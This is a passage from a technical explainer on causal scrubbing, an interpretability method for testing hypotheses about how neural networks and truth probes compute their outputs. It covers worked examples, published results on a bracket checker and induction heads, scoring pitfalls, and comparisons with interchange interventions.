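            value = scrub(that counterpart, partner)
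        otherwise:
            value = the part's normal value on the random example
    return what the node's counterpart in G computes
        from these values

repeat many times:
    pick a random reference
    record scrub(output node, reference)
average the recorded results
```

This example tests the hypothesis that only the association matters, with "Paris is not in Japan" as the reference. The final node has three inputs. For component A, the algorithm picks any statement with a = 0, such as "Rome is in Peru". For component N, it picks any statement at all, such as "Cairo is in Egypt". For the label, it picks any true statement, which gives the same label as the reference. The final node then computes the probe's answer from A's activation on the Rome statement and N's activation on the Cairo statement, and scores that answer against "true".

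The procedure is recursive. If the hypothesis also described how A gets its information, the algorithm would make further swaps in the components that feed A, matching each one to the chosen statement about Rome instead of to the original reference.

The two kinds of swap can be treated as one by giving each irrelevant part a feature with only one possible value, so that every example agrees on it. Redwood Research does this to write hypotheses in which I and G match node for node.

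Choosing partners this way leaves the overall mix of examples unchanged. Suppose the dataset has M examples, and m of them share a certain value of the feature. The reference is in this group with probability m/M, and the algorithm then picks each member with probability 1/m. Every example therefore has a chance of (m/M) × (1/m) = 1/M of being the partner, the same as its chance of being the reference. Redwood Research repeats this argument at each node to prove that scrubbing never changes how often each example is used there, only which examples occur together.

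A small error in the matching step can reverse the verdict. The pseudocode in an early draft of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, matches the partner on the feature of the node that receives the activation, although the text describes matching on the feature of the part that supplies it. In the example above, the receiving node computes whether a equals the label, which is true of every plain statement. The algorithm would therefore take A's activation and the label from two unrelated plain statements if the reference is plain, or from two unrelated negated statements if it is negated. Accuracy would drop to 50%, even though the hypothesis is true.

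The dataset must also contain suitable partners. Redwood Research gives the example of a passage with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular last name right after each. Probably only one passage in a large collection of web text fits. The only available partner would be the reference itself, so the swap would change nothing and test nothing. The partners for each value of each feature are therefore worth counting before the first run. In a dataset of 1,000 statements with the shares above, even the rarest combination of a and n has 100.

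### A separate copy for every path

A hypothesis might claim that a component's output matters along one route but not another. For example, an early head might carry the country's name to both A and N. The name is needed to work out the association but is irrelevant to whether the statement contains "not". Replacing the head's output in the ordinary way would disturb both routes.

Causal scrubbing avoids this by treating each path from the input to the output as if it had its own copy of the network. The early head appears twice. The copy on the path to A runs on a statement that agrees with the reference about the association, and the copy on the path to N runs on one that agrees about the negation. Redwood Research calls the expanded graph *treeified* because the branches never rejoin on their way back to the input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which presents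 a closely related test, explains that claims about paths are strictly more expressive than claims about sets of components.

The number of copies can grow quickly. Testing Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about the bracket checker combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Two heads used 4 inputs each, a third used 42 (one for each position in the string), and the remaining terms shared one.

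Redwood Research acknowledges that, in the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph I. If each level of I has two nodes, and both feed both nodes on the next level, the number of paths doubles with every level. Ten levels give 1,024 paths, and twenty give more than a million.

Hypotheses about readouts are usually much smaller. If a linear probe reads A and N directly, the experimenter can run the subject model once on each statement, store the activations of both components, and recombine them as often as necessary. Thousands of scrubbed runs then take little more compute than the additions. A reporter needs more compute because its own layers have to run again on every new combination.

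### Irrelevant parts: together or apart

When a hypothesis treats several parts as irrelevant, the experimenter must decide whether their replacement activations come from one random example or from several. Redwood Research considers a graph in which two irrelevant parts feed one node and two more feed another. All four activations could come from the same example, each pair could have its own example, or each part could have its own. All three choices are reasonable, but they test slightly different hypotheses.

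The difference can decide the verdict. Suppose a probe's score is

s = z + u + v,

where z is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, u is +3 or −3 at random, and v is always −u. The probe is always right, because u and v cancel. If u and v come from the same random example, they still cancel, and accuracy stays at 100%. If they come from different examples, they have the same sign half the time and add 6 or −6 to the score. That overwhelms z, so the answer is then right only half the time, and accuracy falls to 75%. The pair carries no information about truth, as the first result shows. But the probe relies on the two values matching, which only the second result reveals.

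By default, the algorithm uses one random example for all the irrelevant parts that feed the same node and a fresh one for each other node. If every part had its own example, the result would depend on how the experimenter drew the graph. An attention layer would get one example if drawn as a single node but twelve if drawn as twelve heads. Redwood Research also wants the inputs to each node to keep some of their usual correlations, though its researchers say they don't know which ones matter.

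Using separate examples makes a hypothesis more specific, because it allows more swaps. An experimenter who compares two hypotheses should treat the irrelevant parts the same way in both. Otherwise, a difference in score could come from the sampling rather than the claims.

### Scoring the scrubbed system

Redwood Research compares the average loss of the scrubbed system with two reference points. One is the loss of the original system. The other is the loss after shuffling the labels, so that each answer is scored against the label of a random example. The result is the *loss recovered*:

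loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The percentage of loss recovered is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed system does as badly as one whose answers are unrelated to the labels. It can also be negative or exceed 100%. Redwood Research describes it as an aid for comparing losses, not as a meaningful fraction of the behaviour explained.

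The shuffled baseline makes scores higher than many readers would expect. Suppose the city probe always gives its answer a probability of 90%, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when the probe is right and 2.303 when it is wrong. The average loss is 0.545 with 80% accuracy and 1.204 with shuffled labels, where the probe is right half the time. A constant output of 50%, which carries no information about the label, would have a loss of 0.693 and a score of (1.204 − 0.693)/(1.204 − 0.545), or 77%. The shuffled system has a higher loss than this constant guess because it gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% half the time. The score of a constant guess is therefore worth reporting next to the score of the hypothesis.

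For a readout with yes-or-no answers, the error rate is a simpler measure of loss. The experimenter should also save the readout's original answer on each reference to calculate the agreement rate.

Redwood Research prefers to compare average loss rather than individual outputs, because matching every output would require explaining any behaviour caused by noise. In the extreme case, the experimenter would have to explain every output of a network with random weights, even though the network isn't doing anything interesting.

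A commenter on the appendix gave a contrasting example. Suppose a network computes sin(x), and the experimenter measures its squared error on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed version that computed cos(x) would have the same average error over a full cycle, even though it is a very different function. One reply pointed out that matching individual outputs isn't enough either. A network might compute sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), and a hypothesis that included only one of the three terms would match every output but miss most of the mechanism.

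People use a knowledge readout for its answers on particular statements, so the individual comparison matters more here than it does for a question about average performance. Both numbers come from the same runs, so reporting both requires no extra runs.

### Four hypotheses about one readout

The city probe can now serve as a test case, since we know that it really reports the association.

**H1: the answer represents the truth value.** In G, a single node covers the probe's answer and all the computation leading up to it. This node and the label are the inputs to the scorer. In I, the answer corresponds to t, the statement's truth value. The algorithm may therefore replace the probe's answer on the reference statement with its answer on any other statement that has the same truth value.

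If the reference is "Paris is in France", the replacement comes from a plain true statement 80% of the time and from a negated true statement 20% of the time. The probe outputs "true" on the plain ones and "false" on the negated ones, so the scrubbed output is correct with probability 0.8. The same calculation applies to every reference, so accuracy stays at 80%.

Agreement is different. On a plain reference, the original answer was right, and the scrubbed answer matches it with probability 0.8. On a negated reference, the original answer was wrong, and the scrubbed answer matches it only when it is also wrong, with probability 0.2. The agreement rate is therefore

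0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

**Under H2, the answer depends on the association and the negation.** From here on, G has no separate answer node. A, N and the label feed a single final node, which computes the probe's answer and scores it. In I, the final node receives a and n and combines them correctly. The algorithm takes A's activation from a statement with the same association as the reference, and N's activation from a statement with the same negation as the reference. The probe uses only A, which still carries the same a, so no answer changes. Accuracy is 80% and agreement is 100%.

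Under **H3**, only the association matters. A's activation again comes from a statement with the same a, while N's comes from any statement. The probe's output doesn't depend on N, so the results are again 80% and 100%.

**H4: only the negation matters.** N's activation comes from a statement with the same n, and A's comes from any statement, so the probe's output depends on the association of a random statement. Since a is 1 in 40% + 10% = 50% of the dataset, the scrubbed answer is "true" half the time, regardless of the reference. It therefore matches the label 50% of the time and the original answer 50% of the time.

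With the error rate as the loss, the original loss is 0.2 and the shuffled loss is 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Agreement | Loss recovered | Is it true of this probe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the answer stands for t | 80% | 68% | 100% | No |
| H2: the answer depends on a and n | 80% | 100% | 100% | No |
| H3: only a matters | 80% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| H4: only n matters | 50% | 50% | 0% | No |

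Measured by average accuracy alone, H1 gets a perfect score for any readout, so the score is no evidence about whether a readout tracks truth. The replacement statement has the same label as the reference, and each statement in the dataset is equally likely to be chosen, so the scrubbed accuracy is the readout's ordinary accuracy on a different random statement. Even a readout that answered by flipping a coin would recover its original 50% under the hypothesis that its answer stands for the truth.

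The 68% agreement rate shows that H1 leaves something out, but it doesn't show what. A probe that tracked truth but made random errors on 20% of statements would have the same agreement rate, because its answers to two statements with the same truth value would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Splitting the results by negation distinguishes this probe from the city probe. For the city probe, scrubbing lowers accuracy on plain statements from 100% to 80% and raises it on negated statements from 0% to 80%. These changes cancel in the average because 80% of the statements are plain and 20% are negated, so 0.8 × 20 points lost equals 0.2 × 80 points gained. For the probe with random errors, accuracy would be 80% in both groups before and after scrubbing.

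The experimenter has to think of negation before splitting by it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such features by dividing the inputs into those where a hypothesis works and those where it fails, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups. In a toy logic task, repeating this procedure recovered a full hypothesis from scratch. For H1, the answers would change on 80% of the negated statements and only 20% of the plain ones, a strong hint that negation is the distinguishing feature.

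H2 passes on both measures even though the probe ignores negation. Calling N relevant restricts the swaps at N to statements with the same n, so the algorithm never gives the probe the wrong negation. It also never compares the probe's answer with the answer from I. Adding a supposedly relevant feature to a hypothesis can therefore prevent the swap that would show the feature is unnecessary.

The result also depends on how the experimenter draws H2. Suppose that a and n feed a separate answer node, whose counterpart in I computes t, and that this node feeds the scorer. The algorithm would first choose a statement with the same truth value as the reference, then match a and n to that statement. The agreement rate would be 68%, as for H1. This version adds the false claim that statements with the same truth value are interchangeable once the probe has produced its answer.

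To show that H2 as originally drawn is wrong, the experimenter has to make a swap that should change the answer if H2 is true. One such swap is to run "Paris is in France" with N's activation replaced by its value on "Paris is not in France". Under H2 the answer should become "false", but the probe still answers "true", and swaps like this leave its answer unchanged on every statement. This test is an *interchange intervention*, in which the experimenter compares the new answer predicted by the hypothesis with the real one. It is the usual test in *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for research on the inner workings of neural networks.

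The runs for H3 already include swaps of this kind. N's activation there can come from any statement, so its negation differs from the reference's with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If H2 were true, the answer would flip in those runs, and H3's agreement rate would be 68% instead of 100%. A hypothesis that passes is therefore worth scrubbing again with its features removed one at a time. If the agreement rate doesn't fall, the readout didn't need the removed feature.

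A failed interchange intervention shows that something in H2 is false. The truth probe may ignore N, or N may not carry the negation. Fitting a new probe for n on N's activations helps tell these apart. If the new probe can read the negation there, the information was available and the truth probe didn't use it.

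## What a causal scrubbing score does and does not establish

A perfect score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true, since two false hypotheses about the city probe recovered 100% of the loss. Most published scores fall short of 100%, and one of the inventors of causal scrubbing later admitted not knowing what such scores meant.

### The bracket checker

Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on its bracket checker, a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. The model decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced and is right on 99.99% of random strings. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and if, counting from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier informal work had led the researchers to three claims about how the model checks for balance.

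- Claim 1: only three heads send the output anything it needs. Two of them check that the totals are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket. The other checks the running count.
- Claim 2: the two heads that check the totals read only the first position in the string, where an early head has recorded the overall proportion of opening brackets.
- Claim 3: the head that checks the running count does so separately at every position.

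| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

Each added claim permits more swaps, so the score fell as the hypothesis grew more specific. Claim 2 alone lowered the score by 5 points and claim 3 alone lowered it by 9, but together they lowered it by 21. Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was roughly right but subtly wrong in several places.

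The scores alone would not have shown where the hypothesis was incomplete. An earlier version of claim 1 scored 88% even though it left out the check for an opening bracket at the start. The omission became clear only when the researchers added the check and the score rose to 93%.

To test whether the early head in claim 2 mattered, the researchers replaced its output with the output it gives on a random string. The score fell only from 88% to 84%, so most of the 88% did not depend on that head.

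The full hypothesis can also be compared with a constant guess. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a system that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. The original loss is 0.0003 and the shuffled loss is 4.30, so the constant guess recovers (4.30 − 0.57)/4.30, or 87%. The full hypothesis recovers less, because its loss was 1.22.

Members of the team later agreed that they should have reported this comparison. They still considered the 72% meaningful, because the model is so confident that each error adds a lot to its loss, and rescaling its confidence would probably make the scrubbed model much better than a constant guess. Accuracy partly supports this argument. Under one version of claims 1 and 2, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, almost the same as the constant guess, but classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering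 "unbalanced".

### Induction in a two-layer model

Redwood Research's other test case was *induction*, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model can predict "ley" by finding what followed "urs" before. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads.

An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies a *value* from there. In the usual account, a head in the first layer marks "ley" with the information that "urs" came before it, and this mark supplies the key. The query comes from the second "urs" and the value from "ley" itself, and neither depends on the first layer.

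The researchers tested this account on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, using text in which induction was likely to help. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* defines 0% as the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated passage (0.213) and 100% as the original loss (0.160). Because the zero is set differently for the bracket checker, the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

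| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
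| Treats three of those heads as if they looked only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Testing the parts of the usual account separately would have given no result below 51%, but making all the swaps together left 35%. This gap is the main argument for making every permitted swap in one run.

The researchers preferred their last hypothesis to the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring hypothesis left several heads unscrubbed and reached 91%, but it specified very little about what those heads do. The last one scored 5 points lower but included a definite claim about three of them. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to swap.

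### What a partial score means

A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote in the comments on *causal scrubbing a method for rigorously testing* that his "biggest regret" was having thought that the meaning of the scores was clear. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at around 95%, but he could not tell whether explanations with lower scores were good enough for practical use or so incomplete as to be nearly useless. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

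In a later retrospective on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris was more positive about the metric, calling it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers and saying that nothing simpler could give one number for a whole explanation. Shlegeris was more negative about the field, and took the main finding to be that the scores were low because the explanations really were unimpressive. The low scores helped persuade the team to give up this kind of research. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models, and now recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks.

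The retrospective also suggests that few others took up causal scrubbing because it is tedious to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and the field has not prioritized checking whether explanations are faithful. One respondent agreed that low scores had put people off but listed several successes on very small models. The respondent's own version of the test had largely confirmed a published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Another respondent asked whether the pessimism extended to circuits that nobody tries to label in human terms. The answer was that Shlegeris meant explanations people can fully understand, which leaves open whether unlabelled circuits are useful.

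Results on a larger model were no better. Variengien, at Redwood Research, scrubbed the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. The test kept the circuit's attention heads, let its paths pass through any MLP, and ran everything else on prompts with random names. Shlegeris describes the results as mediocre. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled a later project on detecting hidden triggers in models, where methods inspired partly by causal scrubbing performed worse than simple baselines.

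Since 2024, researchers seem to have described causal scrubbing more often than they have run it. Barez and colleagues call it one of two popular ways to check a causal claim about a network, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) sets out the procedure for networks that estimate the effects of treatments and other causes. In the closest recent application, Gao and colleagues tested their sparse circuits against two similar conditions.

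For a readout, a score clearly below 100% is good evidence that some part of the hypothesis is wrong. It doesn't show how wrong, because the score also depends on the baseline, the readout's confidence and the number of swaps. Differences between hypotheses scored on the same scale, such as the 88% and 84% for the early head, are easier to interpret. The practical test Shlegeris proposed also works well for readouts. An explanation of the city probe should predict which new statements the probe will get wrong, and the hypothesis that only the association matters correctly predicts errors on the negated ones.

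### Gains and losses that cancel

High scores also have problems. Researchers have run causal scrubbing on small synthetic graphs with known workings to see which false hypotheses it would detect. One graph added four digits from left to right, and the hypotheses were the 24 possible orders of addition. The true order had a squared error of 0, as did the same order with the first two digits swapped, which leaves every sum unchanged. The other orders had larger errors, which grew with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis. Shuffling the labels gave a squared error of 68.2.

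Causal scrubbing failed to reject a false hypothesis about a graph whose input was three digits and a final number, either 1 or −1. The correct answer was the sum of all four numbers, but the graph's answer was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the graph ignored the final number.

Scrubbing replaces that number with a random one. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and corrects it. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

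If the graph had made no errors before the swap, the swap could only have done harm and the average would have risen. Readouts do make errors, so cancellation is a serious risk for them. Cancellation is also why the city probe's answers could stand for the truth value with no loss of accuracy, even though a third of them changed.

Redwood Research describes a false hypothesis that does better than break even. A model must either guess a bit it cannot work out or answer "I don't know" for a score of 0. In easy mode, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best policy is to guess in easy mode, which scores 0.5 on average, and to say "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, the model averages 0.25 per round.

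Suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard round where the correct answer is 1, scrubbing can use the model's output from any other hard round with that answer, which is "I don't know", or from an easy round in which the model guessed 1. It uses an easy round half the time, and the resulting answer earns 10, so hard rounds now average 5. Easy rounds drop to 0.25 because half of their guesses become "I don't know". The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times what the model actually earns.

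A scrubbed readout that outperforms the original is a warning sign, because the gain comes from using the correct answer to choose the swap. Hypotheses about knowledge readouts are especially prone to this problem, since they usually include the truth value as a feature.

### Correlations that hide a mistake

Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, because they sort the examples into the same groups. Features that nearly always occur together are almost as hard to separate. Suppose a readout registers only familiar wording, which 95% of true statements have and 5% of false ones. Scrubbing under the false hypothesis that it registers truth would leave its accuracy at 95% and give an agreement rate of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. No swapping rule can fix this, so the experimenter needs different data, such as a set in which half of the true statements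 and half of the false ones have familiar wording. Accuracy and agreement would then both be 50%.

Correlations between components cause a different problem. In the earlier example, taking the values of two components from separate examples hurt performance because the components normally cancelled each other out. It can also improve performance if the components normally reinforce each other's mistakes. Let a readout's error be e, with mean 0 and variance v, and suppose the experimenter represents it as two irrelevant nodes that each contribute e/2. The average squared error remains v if both nodes take their values from one random example, but falls to v/2 if they take them from two, because their errors partly cancel. The readout then looks twice as good only because of how the experimenter drew the graph.

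This happened with the bracket checker, where an early version of claim 3 scored 77%. The researchers raised this to the published 84% by describing more accurately how the model measures the proportion of opening brackets. They could also get from 77% to 84% by splitting the input at each position into four parts and drawing each part from a different string. Some inputs carried a weak signal of imbalance that claim 3 didn't account for, and mixing the parts diluted it. The researchers did not accept this second improvement as real, because the hypothesis also allowed all four parts to come from the same string, and drawing them that way gave 77% again.

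Leaving out a component that works against the others can also hide a gap. In the indirect-object task, some heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the correct name. These heads may be useful elsewhere, by suppressing a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, but they only hurt performance on a dataset where the rule always applies.

A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing even if it omits parts of the mechanism, because their effects can cancel. Suppose the main heads add 3 to the score for "John", an inhibiting head subtracts 1, and an unnoticed helper adds 1, for a total of 3. If the hypothesis includes only the main heads, scrubbing runs the other two on a prompt about different people, so they raise and lower the score for some other name. The score for "John" is still 3, and the hypothesis passes. Scrubbing the two one at a time would reveal both, because the score would be 4 without the inhibitor's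 information and 2 without the helper's.

### Hypotheses that permit too few swaps

The easiest way to score 100% is to claim that everything in the input matters. If every node in the interpretation graph holds a complete copy of the input, each example matches only itself, so scrubbing changes nothing and the hypothesis passes for any readout. Adding the unnecessary negation feature to the city probe was a milder case of this.

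A vague hypothesis can also pass because a single node covers many possible computations. Suppose part of a network takes two numbers, x and y, and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y will score 100% on positive numbers, where the two checks always agree. But the hypothesis is wrong as a description of the individual steps, and it makes bad predictions outside the test data. For example, when x = 2 and y = −1, x is greater than y but 1/x is not less than 1/y.

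Redwood Research has considered limiting how much each hypothesis may restrict the swaps, but has not worked out the details. A simpler precaution is to report, for each node, how many partners an average example has and how often the swap changed the activation. The number of partners matters because a score of 100% is much stronger evidence with 400 partners than with two.

### Sound hypotheses that fail or escape testing

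When a feature is continuous, causal scrubbing may have no exact matches to swap. Suppose a readout indicates whether an event happened before 1905, and the correct hypothesis is that one component carries the year. Many years may have only one event, so there would be no other event from the same year to swap in.

Grouping the events by decade gives each event more partners but introduces errors. An event from 1902 could receive the activation of one from 1908, which would change the answer. If years are evenly spread, the agreement rate within that decade is 50%. If a tenth of the events fall in that decade, the overall rate is 95%, and the 5% disagreement comes from the grouping, not from any flaw in the claim about the component.

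Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent for the method to require perfect matches while its users accept imperfect scores. The generalized version, which allows swaps between nearly equal values, would remove this inconsistency, but it has unsolved problems, including how to combine two hypotheses that assign different probabilities to the possible swaps.

Rare combinations of features make a test weaker without making the hypothesis fail. If an example has m possible partners, including itself, the algorithm picks the example itself with probability 1/m. Let q be the agreement rate when the partner is a different example. The measured rate is then

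1/m + (1 − 1/m)q.

If each example had two possible swap partners, including itself, a hypothesis that was wrong on every genuine swap would still show 50% agreement, compared with 1% if there were a hundred. The experimenter can exclude swaps of an example with itself, or write new matching examples instead of searching for them in existing data.

Stacking many swaps can also turn a small inaccuracy into a large loss. Testing claim 3 on the bracket checker required up to 40 separate inputs for one head, and that head signals an unbalanced string if a problem is detected at any position. If each input had only a 2% chance of containing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Similarly, in the test of the early version of claim 3, the scrubbed model classified most strings as unbalanced, and its loss on balanced strings was 3.61. The researchers found one cause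 by swapping a single position at a time. The last position also held information about the final bracket, which their hypothesis had left out.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer alone, whereas an interchange intervention can make one that should change it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the answer that the hypothesis predicts after such a swap the *counterfactual label*. (Usage varies, and Miller and colleagues note that some papers use "interchange intervention" for activation swaps in general.)

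The share of swaps on which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is. One false hypothesis about the city probe is that its answer depends on both association and negation. To test this, the experimenter replaces the activation of the negation component, N, with its value on a random statement. The hypothesis predicts the reverse of the association whenever that statement is negated, but the probe always outputs the association. The two match only when the random statement is plain, so the accuracy is 80%, compared with 100% agreement under causal scrubbing. If the experimenter took replacement values only from negated statements, the accuracy would be 0%.

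Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, requires a translation from the network's activations to the values in the simple graph. An explanation is correct if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the graph. This should hold for every change and every node, but experimenters usually check only the final outputs.

Interchange interventions rule out the claim that everything matters. If a component held a complete copy of the input, replacing its activation should make the readout answer as if it had received the other statement. The readout won't do this unless the component controls the whole answer. The test also usually compares outputs one at a time, so gains and losses don't cancel.

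Causal scrubbing can be stricter in other cases, particularly when a network has several copies of the same computation. For example, a network might have five components that each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, with an output that follows the majority. A false hypothesis would be that two of them check "at least 5", two check "at most 10", only one checks both, and the output is "yes" if at least four of the five checks succeed.

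Changing any one component can't alter the majority or the result of the false algorithm, so the hypothesis has an accuracy of 100% on single interchange interventions. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, it can replace 7 with 18 in the "at least 5" components and with 1 in the "at most 10" components. Each of those four components then outputs "yes" half the time, and the majority is "yes" with probability 11/16 instead of 1. Early interchange tests changed one node at a time, but newer ones can change several and would also reject this hypothesis. Causal scrubbing can still create combinations that the newer tests can't, because it gives every path its own copy of the network.

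Both methods miss invented steps that don't affect the output. If a reporter answers "No" to everything, scrubbing never changes its answer, whatever the hypothesis. Any algorithm that also always ends in "No" passes an interchange test, even if its intermediate steps are entirely invented. To catch this, the experimenter also has to compare intermediate values, which means fitting a function that translates each activation into the feature it supposedly carries. One such method checks each step separately, so small errors don't build up through the network, but as a result it may accept an explanation that includes only one of two identical mechanisms.

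*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof that fitted translations can match any network to any algorithm if they are flexible enough. Running the same fitting procedure on a readout with random weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from the fitting.

It also cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that swapping part of an activation can succeed through a pathway that is normally dormant, although other researchers dispute how often this happens. For example, suppose a component outputs two numbers, (p, q), where p is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and q is always 0. The readout ignores p and computes r + 2q, where r is 1 or −1 and comes from another component that carries the truth value. Because q is always 0, the first component normally contributes nothing to the readout.

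If a true statement has activation (1, 0), replacing its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component from a false statement gives (0, −1). The readout's score changes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer becomes "false", as the hypothesis predicts. But the swap has moved information from p, which the readout ignores, into q, which otherwise carries none. Swapping the whole activation would have given (−1, 0) and left the answer unchanged, so a full swap is a useful check on any test of a single direction.

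A swap meant to change the answer can also fail when the hypothesis is right. When a reader suggested adding such swaps to causal scrubbing, the team replied that these swaps might push the model too far outside its normal range. There is little risk of this with a truth probe that adds up the contributions of its components, but a reporter might respond unpredictably to an activation in which "Paris" and "not" come from different sentences.

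### Comparing individual answers

Comparing each scrubbed answer with the original one removes the simplest kind of cancellation. On the graph that was always 2 too high, scrubbing left the average error at 2 but moved half of the answers up or down by 2. The average size of the change was therefore 1, which is enough to show that the hypothesis is false.

Redwood Research objects that comparing individual outputs penalizes harmless noise. Networks often store more features than they have neurons, so one neuron may carry two unrelated features that interfere with each other slightly. An explanation of how the network uses one feature can treat this interference as random, in which case causal scrubbing replaces it with interference from another example. This changes individual outputs but not the average loss. Redwood Research considers such an explanation correct, as long as the network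 has no special mechanism for reducing the interference.

Critics of this position reply that anything that changes the outputs is part of the mechanism. A leftover memorized rule might not affect average performance on one dataset but ruin it on another. Someone who dismissed the rule as noise would be wrong about how the network generalizes.

For a readout with yes-or-no answers, comparing the answers instead of the raw scores avoids some of the disagreement. Suppose truth contributes 1 or −1 to the score and interference contributes 0.3 or −0.3 at random. Taking the interference from another example changes the score by 0.6 half the time but never changes the answer. The agreement rate is therefore 100%, whereas a comparison of raw scores would count the noise as a failure.

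Noise large enough to change verdicts matters to anyone who relies on them. Whether it also counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the changes follow a pattern. To check, an experimenter could fit a simple model on half of the statements to predict which answers will change, then test it on the other half. If a statement's length or topic predicts the changes, the hypothesis has probably left something out. If nothing does, noise is a reasonable explanation, though the experimenter may have missed a relevant feature.

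### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing tests one prediction of a hypothesis, which is that the average result will stay the same if the experimenter makes every permitted swap at random. A true hypothesis also implies that no smaller or more selective set of permitted swaps will worsen the result, so Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary look for a set that does.

The adversary adds details to the hypothesis, and a swap is then allowed only if both the original and the addition allow it. If the score changes a lot, the original left out something important. In the guessing game, the adversary would add the mode as a feature. Hard rounds could then take outputs only from other hard rounds, and the average would return from 2.625 to the true 0.25. In the example with "John", adding the inhibiting head would lower the score from 3 to 2, which would show that the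 main heads don't explain everything.

Additions of this kind can't catch every false hypothesis. On the graph with the final number of 1 or −1, the adversary can only divide the examples into smaller groups and require partners to come from the same group. The error is 2 plus the replacement number minus the original, which is never negative. Within any group, the original and its replacement have the same average, so the average error is 2 however the adversary draws the groups.

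A stronger adversary can choose the replacement. If it always inserts 1, the error is 2 when the original number was 1 and 4 when it was −1. The average error rises to 3, and the false hypothesis fails. The hypothesis permits this replacement because, if it were true, the final number wouldn't matter.

Choosing the worst permitted swap gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is than averaging over swaps, and it is more likely to involve an unnatural combination of activations. Searching through many swaps will also turn up some that look harmful by chance. The experimenter can control for this by choosing the swaps on one set of statements and measuring the damage on another.

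There is also no complete way to carry out the search, and Redwood Research suspects that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. Its own proposal requires combining the adversary's hypothesis with the original one, which is impossible when the adversary redraws the network in a way that doesn't fit the original graph. For a linear probe that reads a handful of components, the graphs are simple and an experimenter can try every pair of stored activations. The graph of a reporter with many layers of its own can be redrawn in far more ways, so a failed search for a harmful swap is weaker evidence.

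## Testing whether a model uses what a truth probe reads

Causal scrubbing can explain how a truth probe produces its outputs without showing whether the subject model uses the same information. The simplest way to test whether the model uses it is to make one intervention and measure both the shift in the probe's score and the change in the model's answer.

### One intervention, two measurements

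Suppose a linear probe with weights w reads an activation h, and an experimenter replaces h with h + Δ. The probe's score changes by w·Δ, which the experimenter can calculate without running the model's later layers. The effect on the model depends on what those layers do with Δ, so the experimenter has to run them to measure it. For a true-or-false question, recording both the answer and the model's *margin*, which is its score for "True" minus its score for "False", is useful because the margin can change a lot without changing the answer.

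| Readout's score | Model's answer | What the result supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Changes | The readout and the model both depend on something the intervention altered | They depend on different parts of it, or the intervention did general damage |
| Moves | Stays | The model's answer doesn't need this part of what the readout reads | Later layers compensated, or the margin was too large to change sign |
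| Stays | Changes | The model uses something that the readout misses | The intervention did general damage |
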